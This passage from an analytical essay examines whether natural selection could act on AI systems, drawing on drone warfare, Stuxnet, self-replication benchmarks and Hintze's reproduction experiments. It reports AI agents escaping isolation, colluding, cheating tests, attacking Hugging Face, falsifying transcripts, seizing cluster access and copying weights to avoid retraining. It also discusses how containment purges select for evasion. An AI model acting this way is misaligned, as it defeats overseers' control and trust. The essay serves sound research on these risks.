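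The arithmetic markets give a rough idea of how much checking is needed. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors, but their averages can be combined. Suppose buyers check a share *v* of the answers and charge a fine of 500 for each error they find. An agent like those from the market with fines writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, so it pays 443 + 30*v* per round. An agent like those from the other market writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time, so it pays 160 + 450*v*.

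The accurate agent is cheaper only if buyers check more than about 67% of the answers. If the fine were 5,000, checking about 7% would be enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for rare checks if a check reveals the error and whoever chooses the agents pays the fine.

Better information for buyers can't protect people outside the sale. A buyer who uses an AI system to make a sexual image of another person without consent gets what they wanted, while the person in the image suffers. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users could see exactly how well other people's assistants had done for them, and this information helped selfish assistants spread. In such cases, competition will favour safer systems only if a law or a court makes the seller or the user pay for the harm.

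## What military competition would select for

Hendrycks's argument covers armed forces as well as companies, but selection would favour different traits in war than in a market, because the buyer of a weapon wants it to do harm and an enemy keeps trying to make it fail.

An attack drone explodes when it hits its target, but armies copy its design, including the software and the trained vision model that picks out a tank. Engineers introduce variation when they try a new antenna or retrain the model. A design spreads when an army orders more of it or a rival workshop imitates it. It fails when orders stop because too many of its drones miss, lose their signal or cost too much.

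The enemy can also copy a design. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an opponent can replicate drone hardware within weeks. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to slow the copying.

### Drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest real example. By 2025, drones were attacking 80–85% of front-line targets there, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations* (2025). Most of these drones depend on radio. A jammer finds the operator's frequency and broadcasts a stronger signal on it (Ukrainska Pravda, *A shield against FPV drones*, 2025). The drone then crashes or, if it can, flies home.

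CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how Russia has changed the Geran, a long-range attack drone that began as an Iranian design in 2022. Two factories modify it separately, test the changes in combat and keep those that work.

| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2023** | Somebody taped a phone modem to a Geran's tail, probably to report its position | Nearly all Gerans carried a standard version by June 2025 |
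| **September 2024** | A Geran flew with a Starlink satellite terminal | It never became standard |
| **January 2025** | Gerans used satellite receivers with eight antenna elements, up from four in 2023 | A version with 16 appeared by March |
| **Summer 2025** | Radios linked the drones in a network, so operators could steer them in flight | All series had them by early 2026 |

Extra antenna elements help a drone keep its satellite navigation when several jammers are operating. Four elements can resist three sources of interference, and eight can resist seven. Changes could reach combat quickly. A Geran drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025 had a receiver installed only a week earlier.

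Much of this is ordinary engineering. When engineers add antennas because they have seen drones jammed, the change belongs in the second term of the Price equation, not the selection term. The choice between the modem and the Starlink terminal looks more like selection, since Russia tried both and scaled up only one.

People on both sides select which drones to build. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, started in volunteers' garages and first appeared in combat in May 2024. The Russian state then paid for mass production. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, which does a similar job at perhaps ten or more times the price.

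Ukrainian units choose drones in an online market. They exchange points earned from kills confirmed on video for the drones, so the most effective units get the most drones (Vernon, *Fighting for Survival*). Manufacturers also adjust their products to what soldiers ask for, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift*. A July 2026 report from Columbia SIPA recommended that the US military adopt parts of the points system.

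This is a breeder scenario because people control the copying, but they don't fully control the selection criterion. Karl Sims could change his trial when his simulated creatures won by falling over, but a general can't decide whether the enemy uses jamming. A points system also rewards only the behavior that somebody counts. If a kill earns points and obeying an order to turn back earns none, obedience will spread only if it happens to correlate with killing or if buyers separately require it.

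### How useful traits could weaken control

The clearest advantage of AI in the Ukraine war is that it lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link. CSIS's 2025 study found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. If one drone in a hundred had autonomous navigation, those drones succeeded 75% of the time and the rest 15%, and an army ordered each type in proportion to its hits, autonomous drones would make up more than half of the fleet after three rounds of orders. Real armies move more slowly, partly because the equipment costs money. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 enhanced with AI.

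A commander can use a drone's control link to call off an attack, but an enemy can jam it. The Russian V2U drone uses AI to find its own targets. Ukrainian specialists found phone modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but no communication equipment in those recovered that October and November. The later drones had no control signal to jam, and no operator could have recalled them.

In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven Russian V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. If the account is right, the drones chose a target their commanders hadn't chosen. But watching an attack doesn't show why the drones went where they did, and the report gives no direct evidence of what the software was doing. Russia went on using the drones. In the same month, a Ukrainian expert cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details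 Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day and that this use was training their AI.

Jamming doesn't always favour autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces had fitted some Molniyas with fibre-optic cables by late September 2025. A cable can't be jammed and keeps the operator in control, though it reduces the drone's range and the size of its warhead. The Geran moved towards more human control, in the opposite direction from the V2U. The first Gerans followed a fixed route and had no communications link, while later ones let an operator watch live video and change the target. Combat favoured this change because an operator could find better targets and steer around defences.

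*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that AI will speed up combat until people can't follow it, which will push armies to hand more decisions to AI. It warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to a false alarm, and then to each other, before anyone can intervene. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but an automated system might have retaliated.

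Suppose two countries each have a warning system with a one in a thousand chance per day of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 52%. If officers catch nine out of ten, the chance that one gets past them falls to 7%. Yet a system that responds without officers would be faster in every exercise and work properly on almost every day, so the people choosing between the two would rarely see the protection they had lost by removing the officers.

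Concealment helps a system survive, but a drone that stays silent to avoid detection can't report its position to its own side either. Software that hides from an enemy's security staff may be equally hard for its owners to monitor. Some forms of concealment avoid this problem. Encryption, for example, can hide a system's workings from the enemy while its owners keep the key.

Resistance to being disabled is harder to reconcile with control, because the enemy can try to exploit any command that stops a weapon. If the enemy can forge the stop signal on 5% of missions, a design that ignores the signal completes about 5% more missions. If factories then build each design in proportion to the missions it completes, the ratio of weapons that ignore the signal to weapons that obey it doubles in about fourteen rounds of production. Commanders who seldom need to stop a weapon might not notice the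 change. Better authentication would remove most of this advantage, but it can't get a genuine order through a jammed link. Somebody still has to decide whether a weapon that loses contact should abort, which rewards jamming, or continue. The Molniya continues if its operator has already locked it onto a target.

No controlled experiment on military selection appears to have been published. One could breed drone software in simulated battles, with jamming in only some of them, and measure how often the survivors obeyed an order to turn back. Researchers can't isolate the effect of jamming on obedience from the war in Ukraine, because both sides change many things at once. Much of the evidence also comes from wreckage that Ukrainians recovered, so it overrepresents drones that came down within their reach.

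### Stuxnet and NotPetya

States have already lost control of self-copying software that involved no AI. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. It spread through USB sticks and local networks to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet, where it made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings.

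The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet's makers had limited its damage much better than its copying. It attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so most infected computers suffered little harm.

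NotPetya had no such limits. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. It used stolen passwords and flaws in Windows to move through company networks, and it scrambled files so that victims had no practical way to recover them. It reached multinational companies through their connections to Ukraine, and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion.

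Stuxnet and NotPetya show loss of control over copying, but neither evolved by natural selection. Programmers wrote the several versions of Stuxnet, and neither program produced inherited variations that could compete as it spread. An armed force might have a reason to build a program that does produce such variations. A program that has lost contact with its makers can't receive updates, so one that could alter itself would last longer against defenders who had learned to recognise it.

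### Armed forces as breeders

Armed forces may nevertheless select more strictly for obedience than markets do. A weapon that ignores orders can kill the soldiers who use it or start a fight their government doesn't want. These harms fall on the buyer, and in the commercial example competition favoured obedient agents under that condition. Armies also test weapons before fielding them and can hold officers responsible for their use. Even in Ukraine, where the pressure for autonomy is intense, CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decision to attack.

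Strict breeding would make weapons obedient to their commanders but not necessarily safe for everyone else, because civilians on the other side have no say in which designs an army buys. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that automation could let military leaders blame a machine for violations of the laws of war, which would weaken one of the deterrents that protect civilians.

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures rarer and less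 harmful. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart of approval decisions and a working group, but no major new limits.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the directive is meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be terminated. These requirements work directly against the traits that jamming might favour. A drone without a radio link could meet the last requirement only by stopping itself.

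The policy was under pressure in 2026. In January, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition penalises developers who keep constraints. But the Pentagon was objecting to a supplier limiting the Pentagon's choices, and it had no reason to want weapons that disobeyed it.

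In June, President Trump ordered the directive revised within 90 days. Gallego feared that haste would shorten testing or make commanders less able to exercise judgement. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare and said that war was changing faster than the process to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

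A memo Hegseth signed two days earlier sped up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must now weigh the risk of delaying a system alongside the risk of using it. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but a fault that one review misses can spread through every service. Fast copiers in Avida spread the same way after passing a single test.

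Other new rules tighten control. Since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical code in the department's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. Like the lineage records that Rana and Singh want, these records could help investigators trace an inherited fault.

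A strict breeder may fall behind a less strict enemy. If a six-month review of the Geran's eight-element receiver had begun in January 2025, two newer designs would have flown before it ended. Armies could reduce this problem by changing antennas and engines quickly but taking longer to review changes to the software that decides when a weapon attacks and when it stops. That would work against jamming, but less well against countermeasures that defeat the decision software itself.

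## Can today's AI systems reproduce with inherited variation?

In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems would have to spread without armies choosing to order more of a drone or users choosing to download a model. A system would need to make working copies of itself, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and they would need enough computing power to keep running. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. NotPetya copied itself around the world without evolving. The prompts in the simulated arithmetic market evolved, but the experimenters' program copied them and ran them on computers that other people paid for.

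### Tests of copying

In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that AI agents had copied the file containing their own weights and started a new instance from it. In another test in 2025, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B did this in 70% of attempts. However, the agent already had access to the machine that received the copy, whereas outside a laboratory it would first have to gain access to one.

RepliBench, a benchmark published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests separately whether an agent can obtain a model's weights, obtain computing power, install a copy and keep the copy running. In one task, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models from summer 2025 had rates above 60%.

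AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, because the tests were simplified and an agent would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it has a 13% chance of completing all four. The models were also worse at installing copies and keeping them running than at obtaining money and computing power.

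Success rates also depend on how many tries a model gets. With ten tries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups more than half the time. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time. A replicator that can easily retry may not need a higher success rate per try.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers only models released up to mid-2025, and a more complete test has appeared since.

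That test came from the research group Palisade. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The agent also had to install the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The results below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

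| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| **GPT-5** (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.4** (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| **Qwen3.5-122B** | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |

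The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months measures Claude's success at copying Qwen, not itself. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Their skill therefore helped Qwen leave more copies, but those copies did not inherit it. Only the Qwen models reproduced, and the difference between the two in the table could be due to chance.

The researchers also made the targets easy to break into. Each server had one known type of weakness, none of the usual defences, and a stored login that gave access to the whole machine. The prompt gave the server's address. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

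In tests of whether copies could make further copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts from a first copy and 6% from a second, again excluding refusals. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline doesn't show that the copies had become worse at copying. At a 9% success rate, a copy would need about a dozen attempts to produce more than one working copy on average. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. This single chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

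A person had told these agents to replicate. AISI had seen no model try to do so spontaneously by the time of its report, though researchers have provoked such attempts. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. But a lineage can evolve no matter who starts it, as in Tierra, where Ray wrote the first program by hand.

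Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy removed it from the abilities that trigger a set of stricter safeguards. OpenAI's framework now treats it as a research topic, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

### What a model can pass on to its offspring

A model that copies its own weights exactly can't evolve, because selection has no differences to act on. Hintze therefore compared several ways a language model could reproduce.

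| What the parent passes on | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its exact weights** | Nowhere | Copying a file | Replicates but can't evolve |
| **A program that trains the offspring** | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model | Evolves |
| **Its weights, with random changes** | The changes | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
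| **A program and lessons from the parent** | Errors in writing out the program | Days of computing | Copies the program well but the knowledge poorly |
| **Its weights, trained further on inherited text** | Changes to the text | Further training | Not tested |

To find out whether mutations were inherited, Hintze added comments to the program that his small models wrote out. Computers ignore comments, so errors there did no harm. One offspring had "evs." in place of the word "ever". All 20 of its own offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

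When every model had the same computing budget, selection improved copying mostly through two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. The first mutation made the network slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. Exact copies rose from 2 of 24 offspring to 12 of 21 in the model where the first mutation appeared, then to 21 of 25 in the model where the second appeared. All 88 working models in the final generation descended from both mutants.

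Passing on mutated weights avoids training, but it worked badly when Hintze tested it on the block-catching game. The ancestor handled 50% of trials correctly, and its surviving descendants averaged only 57–60% after up to 5,000 generations. Each model produced a text of 2,030 characters, and 1,430 of them were code for copying. A random change to the text was therefore more likely to damage the copying than to improve the play.

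The program of the lineage that learned to play perfectly concentrated variation in the 64 letters controlling its play, so the lineage could try new moves while its copying code stayed mostly intact. This arrangement seems important if an AI lineage is to improve at something besides copying. Abilities that nothing selects for can still decay. Another of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that didn't affect its fitness, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps.

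All these models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also tried a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million. Its developer had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far too many for the model to write out for its offspring. Instead, the parent generated text, and a new network with random weights learned to imitate it.

After training on two billion tokens, the offspring could copy the reproductive program almost perfectly, but it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. If every generation kept a third, a great-grandchild would have less than 4% of the original advantage. Hintze measured only one generation this way, but he expects each later generation to lose more, starting with whatever the parent rarely writes about.

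Making this one poor copy took two days on a rented H200, a powerful AI chip, or three on a high-end graphics card. Training on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 such offspring on one graphics card would take about four and a half years. More training might not close the gap with the parent, because Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage, though a straight line fits the data as well.

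Models small enough to teach their offspring this way can't write the program that does the teaching. When Hintze asked other models to write a self-replicating program, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models. The smaller of those two has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. None of the 18 models he ran on his own computers succeeded.

The untested method in the table avoids most of these costs, because the offspring starts with everything its parent has learned and further training changes only part of it. People already do something similar with the open-weight models on Hugging Face. In Hintze's version, the model would have to do this work itself and pass on an altered copy of the training text along with the weights.

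### Prompts, notes and surrounding code

Inherited differences can be in code or prompts rather than weights, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the arithmetic market. Code and prompts are also much easier to copy because they are smaller. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 60 million times as much as a 2,000-character prompt.

Palisade's agents passed on their prompt as well as their weights and harness. They also set up each copy's software with different startup scripts and settings. Natural selection could act on these differences if later copies inherited them and they affected how often copying succeeded. We can't tell from the published success rates whether either was true.

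Refusals could create a stronger selection pressure. Qwen3.5-122B refused the initial task in 77 of 124 runs, so those runs produced no copies. A variant that never refused, and otherwise did equally well, would leave about 2.6 times as many copies. Air and colleagues found that refusals depended partly on the wording of the prompt. If prompts varied from copy to copy, selection could favour wording that made refusals rarer. A trait that developers train into a model, such as refusal, could then lose its effect without any change to the weights. Palisade's agents didn't evolve in this way.

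A prompt can also spread without the model being copied. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a text that spread between applications built on language models. Such a text uses models that are already running, so it needs no expensive chips of its own, but it depends on a model that somebody else controls. If the operator replaces that model, every copy of the text may behave differently at once, even though the wording was inherited perfectly.

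So heritable variation is cheap to produce, and some AI agents can copy themselves, but the experiments have mostly shown these abilities separately.

### The cost of keeping a copy running

Model weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Air and colleagues say renting both costs $5–8 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $120–192 a day to cover its own rent. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, an older chip, at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. Air and colleagues expect that it could also run on consumer hardware.

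The cost grows with the population. If a population started with one copy of Qwen3.5-122B and doubled every week, there would be 1,024 copies after ten weeks. They would need 2,048 H100s and cost at least $123,000 a day. A larger model would cost more per copy. One with a trillion parameters, stored at about one byte each, would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights.

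Running copies on stolen machines avoids rental costs, but the copies still need the same hardware. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. Hintze thinks the demands of current large models would make it easy to detect copies spreading secretly. Both expect this obstacle to shrink as hardware and methods improve. A lineage might adapt by switching to a smaller model, but that model would still need the abilities required for copying.

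The computing resources a model needs could also act as a selection pressure. If two variants copy themselves equally well, but one needs half the memory and can run on twice as many machines, that one will leave more successors. Programs in Tierra became shorter under a similar pressure. This pressure would favor models that need fewer resources, which might be less capable in other ways, while competition for paid work could favor more capable ones.

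### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents still found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

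OpenAI's test runs launched the agents on the message board, and more joined on 10 and 11 July as OpenAI started further batches. The growth in their number therefore isn't evidence that the agents copied themselves.

Earlier agents passed information to later ones. The agent that founded the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task arrived, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a dossier of unfinished research into cheating on the test. The new agent, which METR describes as a designated successor, took a similar name and later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this successor.

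This was a kind of inheritance, but not from parent to offspring. The successor had much in common with its predecessor because they had the same task. For this to count as heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense, the successor would have to resemble its predecessor more than other agents did. The dossier and the similar name make that plausible for its plans and role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that agents adopted goals from one another and built on each other's discoveries. The notes, techniques and goals are therefore better candidates for replicators in this incident than the agents are.

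Evidence of selection is much weaker. Researchers would have to show that some notes spread more than others because of what they contained, and that later versions kept the successful features. The message record might allow this if researchers could separate the effect of a note's content from the effect of being posted early by luck. But agents had tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying passages in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though always on a small scale.

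The attack didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most already had the correct answer, which they had got by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it. If OpenAI had copied agents according to their scores, an agent that submitted its answer and stopped would have been copied just as often as one that attacked Hugging Face. There was also no sign that the attack led to more agents, the kind of link Boudry thinks selfish goals need in order to evolve.

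The history of the message board suggests that behaviour could also have persisted through training. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared service, starting with a request for a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which erased the messages, but agents had created a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that these agents came from a model trained while the earlier board existed.

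The messages were gone, but a habit of looking for other agents might have survived in the weights. OpenAI suspects that the habit started in training where agents were supposed to work together, and spread to tasks where they weren't. Researchers would have to compare this model with one trained the same way but without access to the earlier board to find out whether the board mattered.

The incident came closest to selection during training. OpenAI found that training reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model. As with the hypothetical agent that learned to disable its monitor, behaviours competed inside one model, and no population of models reproduced. But when OpenAI ran that model as many separate agents, each agent started with whatever the model had learned.

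### Other incidents in 2026

Agents had reached the internet without permission before July. During training in May, some did so partly by using information that other agents had left in their notes. OpenAI had also started these agents, and they passed on text. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exploited real flaws and escaped from its test environment. They say that no weights were transferred and the model did not replicate, so the incident is evidence about the ability to break out, not about heredity or selection.

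The events after the attack on Hugging Face raise the question of persistence most clearly. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. Such access could remove one of the main obstacles to replication, because an agent wouldn't need to earn money to rent machines. But an agent with access to computers hasn't necessarily run copies of itself on them, and a company can shut down its own cluster.

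OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the model that had driven most of the activity. It could do so because it held those weights. OpenAI expects that many other models will soon have similar abilities, including open ones that no developer can recall.

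## Could AI systems that spread on their own be contained?

If AI systems spread to computers that belonged to many different people, no company could stop them by quarantining one set of weights. Defenders would have to find and delete the copies, and would probably miss some. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of an arms race between evolving AI and the people trying to control it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that an imperfect containment measure "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects for whatever gets past it.

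### How a purge selects for evasion

They compare containment to treating an infection with antibiotics. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and any resistant ones take over the space and food. Resistant bacteria kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, the Pulitzer Center reports.

A calculation shows how quickly the same thing could happen to software. Suppose there are a million copies of a self-copying AI system, and 1,000 of them have an inherited variation that helps them hide. Each purge deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the evasive ones. The survivors of both kinds then multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again.

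| Purge | Evasive share beforehand | Copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.1% | 10,100 |
| **Second** | 1% | 10,900 |
| **Third** | 9% | 18,200 |
| **Fourth** | 50% | 55,000 |
| **Fifth** | 91% | 91,800 |
| **Sixth** | 99% | 99,100 |

The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows tenfold with every purge. Defenders would see little difference between the results of the first two purges, but by the sixth, the same method would leave almost ten times as many survivors as it did at first.

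However, the table assumes that the population recovers fully after each purge. Without regrowth, three purges would leave about one copy of each kind, and a fourth would probably remove those too. The outcome depends on whether copies multiply faster than people remove them. Copies that double every week increase sixteenfold in four weeks. If defenders purge them every four weeks, the ordinary copies fall to 16% of their previous number over each cycle, but the evasive ones increase by 60%. If defenders purge every two weeks, both populations shrink, and the evasive copies die out in about four months.

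The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is right that any imperfect control selects for escape, but a population under strong selection to escape can still die out. One example is smallpox, which Boudry mentions as the only infectious disease people have eradicated (vets have since eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease). The vaccination campaigns never reached everybody, but the virus didn't evolve a way around the vaccine.

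The biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read argued in 2017 that pathogens rarely evolve resistance to vaccines partly because a vaccine acts before the pathogen has multiplied inside its host, whereas a drug usually acts on a population that is already large and varied. Vaccines also tend to produce immunity to several parts of a pathogen at once. By the same reasoning, fixing security flaws before AI copies arrive should lead to less resistance than hunting for the copies afterwards.

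When doctors can't eradicate an infection, they may be able to delay resistance by leaving as many susceptible bacteria as the patient can tolerate. Laboratory experiments confirm that susceptible bacteria can hold resistant ones back by competing with them. The same approach might work for AI copies that compete for a limited number of vulnerable computers, since deleting the ordinary copies makes room for the evasive ones. But the defenders would have to tolerate whatever harm the ordinary copies did.

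### The record of viruses and worms

Boudry thinks computer viruses are the closest thing we have to feral AI. They have spread since the 1980s, and he describes the result as a permanent arms race in which neither side wins and nothing truly catastrophic happens.

The early history supports him. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers across a network. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. That was roughly a tenth of the just over 60,000 computers then on the internet. Experts at universities removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage.

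Morris's worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have protected their machines by faking one, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or failed, so people noticed the worm almost at once.

The auditors also found that the program could have caused widespread damage with a few changes. The mild outcome therefore depended on what Morris chose to write as well as on the defenders.

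Later worms left defenders less time. In 2003, SQL Slammer infected most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes, although Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. Nobody could have organised a response that quickly, whereas Boudry expects defenders to catch up long before a program has infected every computer. Slammer spread no further mainly because it could infect only computers running certain Microsoft database software. If a large share of the world's computers shared a flaw, the defenders' speed would matter much more.

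Malware has also changed mostly because people rewrote it. In the first version of the Code Red worm, released in July 2001, every copy attacked the same list of addresses, so it spread slowly. About a week later, a version in which each copy made its own list infected 359,000 computers.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, is the best example of containment leading to evasion. Every day, its copies generated a list of 250 internet addresses where they would look for instructions. Defenders began to register those addresses first, and the worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day. Containment favored versions that could evade it, as Müller and colleagues expect, but the variation came from people rewriting the worm.

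Some computer viruses alter themselves. A polymorphic virus encrypts its code with a new key each time it copies itself, so that scanners can't recognise it by its appearance. But its behaviour stays the same, and a copy that happens to look harmless doesn't pass that appearance on to its own copies, so selection can't build on it. Christoph Adami, who helped create Avida, wrote with two colleagues in 2008 that malware still changed only its appearance. They warned that programs able to change their own behaviour could adapt to new defences as biological viruses do.

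A minor exception occurred in the 1990s, when Microsoft Word sometimes damaged macros, the small programs that some viruses used to spread through documents. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described damaged viruses that could still copy themselves, and others that had picked up macros from a different virus in the same document. These changes were heritable and nobody had written them, but they mainly caused trouble for people cataloguing the viruses.

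Boudry calls malware "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". Although it is a good experiment on copying, it is a poor one on natural selection, because little of the variation was both heritable and accidental. This helps his case in one respect, since people who write malware find ways round defences far more efficiently than random errors do. Defenders have still avoided lasting catastrophe, although NotPetya cost companies billions of dollars.

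### Parasites that destroy their hosts

Boudry also argues from biology that feral AI would be unlikely to wipe people out, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and viruses often become less deadly over time. A reader of his blog gave the usual explanation that a dead host can't infect anyone else.

This explanation is incomplete. The number of new hosts that a parasite reaches from each old one is

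rate of spread × time before the host dies or gets rid of it

A mild program that spreads to a new computer every 50 days and goes unnoticed for 100 days spreads to two computers from each host. A destructive program that spreads every three days reaches four, even if the damage gets its host switched off after twelve days. Selection favours the destructive program unless the damage shortens its time in the host by a larger factor than it speeds up its spread.

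Rabbits in Australia show both effects. In 1950, the authorities released the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains then took over because their hosts lived longer, so more mosquitoes picked up the virus. But the most common of these strains still killed most infected rabbits, and as the rabbits evolved resistance, the virus became deadlier again.

A parasite can also wipe out one host species if it can live on others. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a skin fungus had contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, including about 90 that were probably extinct.

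Partial protection can help more harmful strains spread. The vaccine against Marek's disease keeps chickens alive but doesn't stop them from passing on the virus. In experiments that Read and colleagues published in 2015, unvaccinated birds died too quickly to spread the deadliest strains, but vaccinated birds survived and spread them. Backups and automatic restarts could have a similar effect if they kept infected computers running without removing the infection.

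Computer worms have also spread successfully while harming their hosts. In 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers in half an hour and overwrote parts of their hard disks. Destroying a host did little to slow the worm's spread because the worm could send out thousands of copies first.

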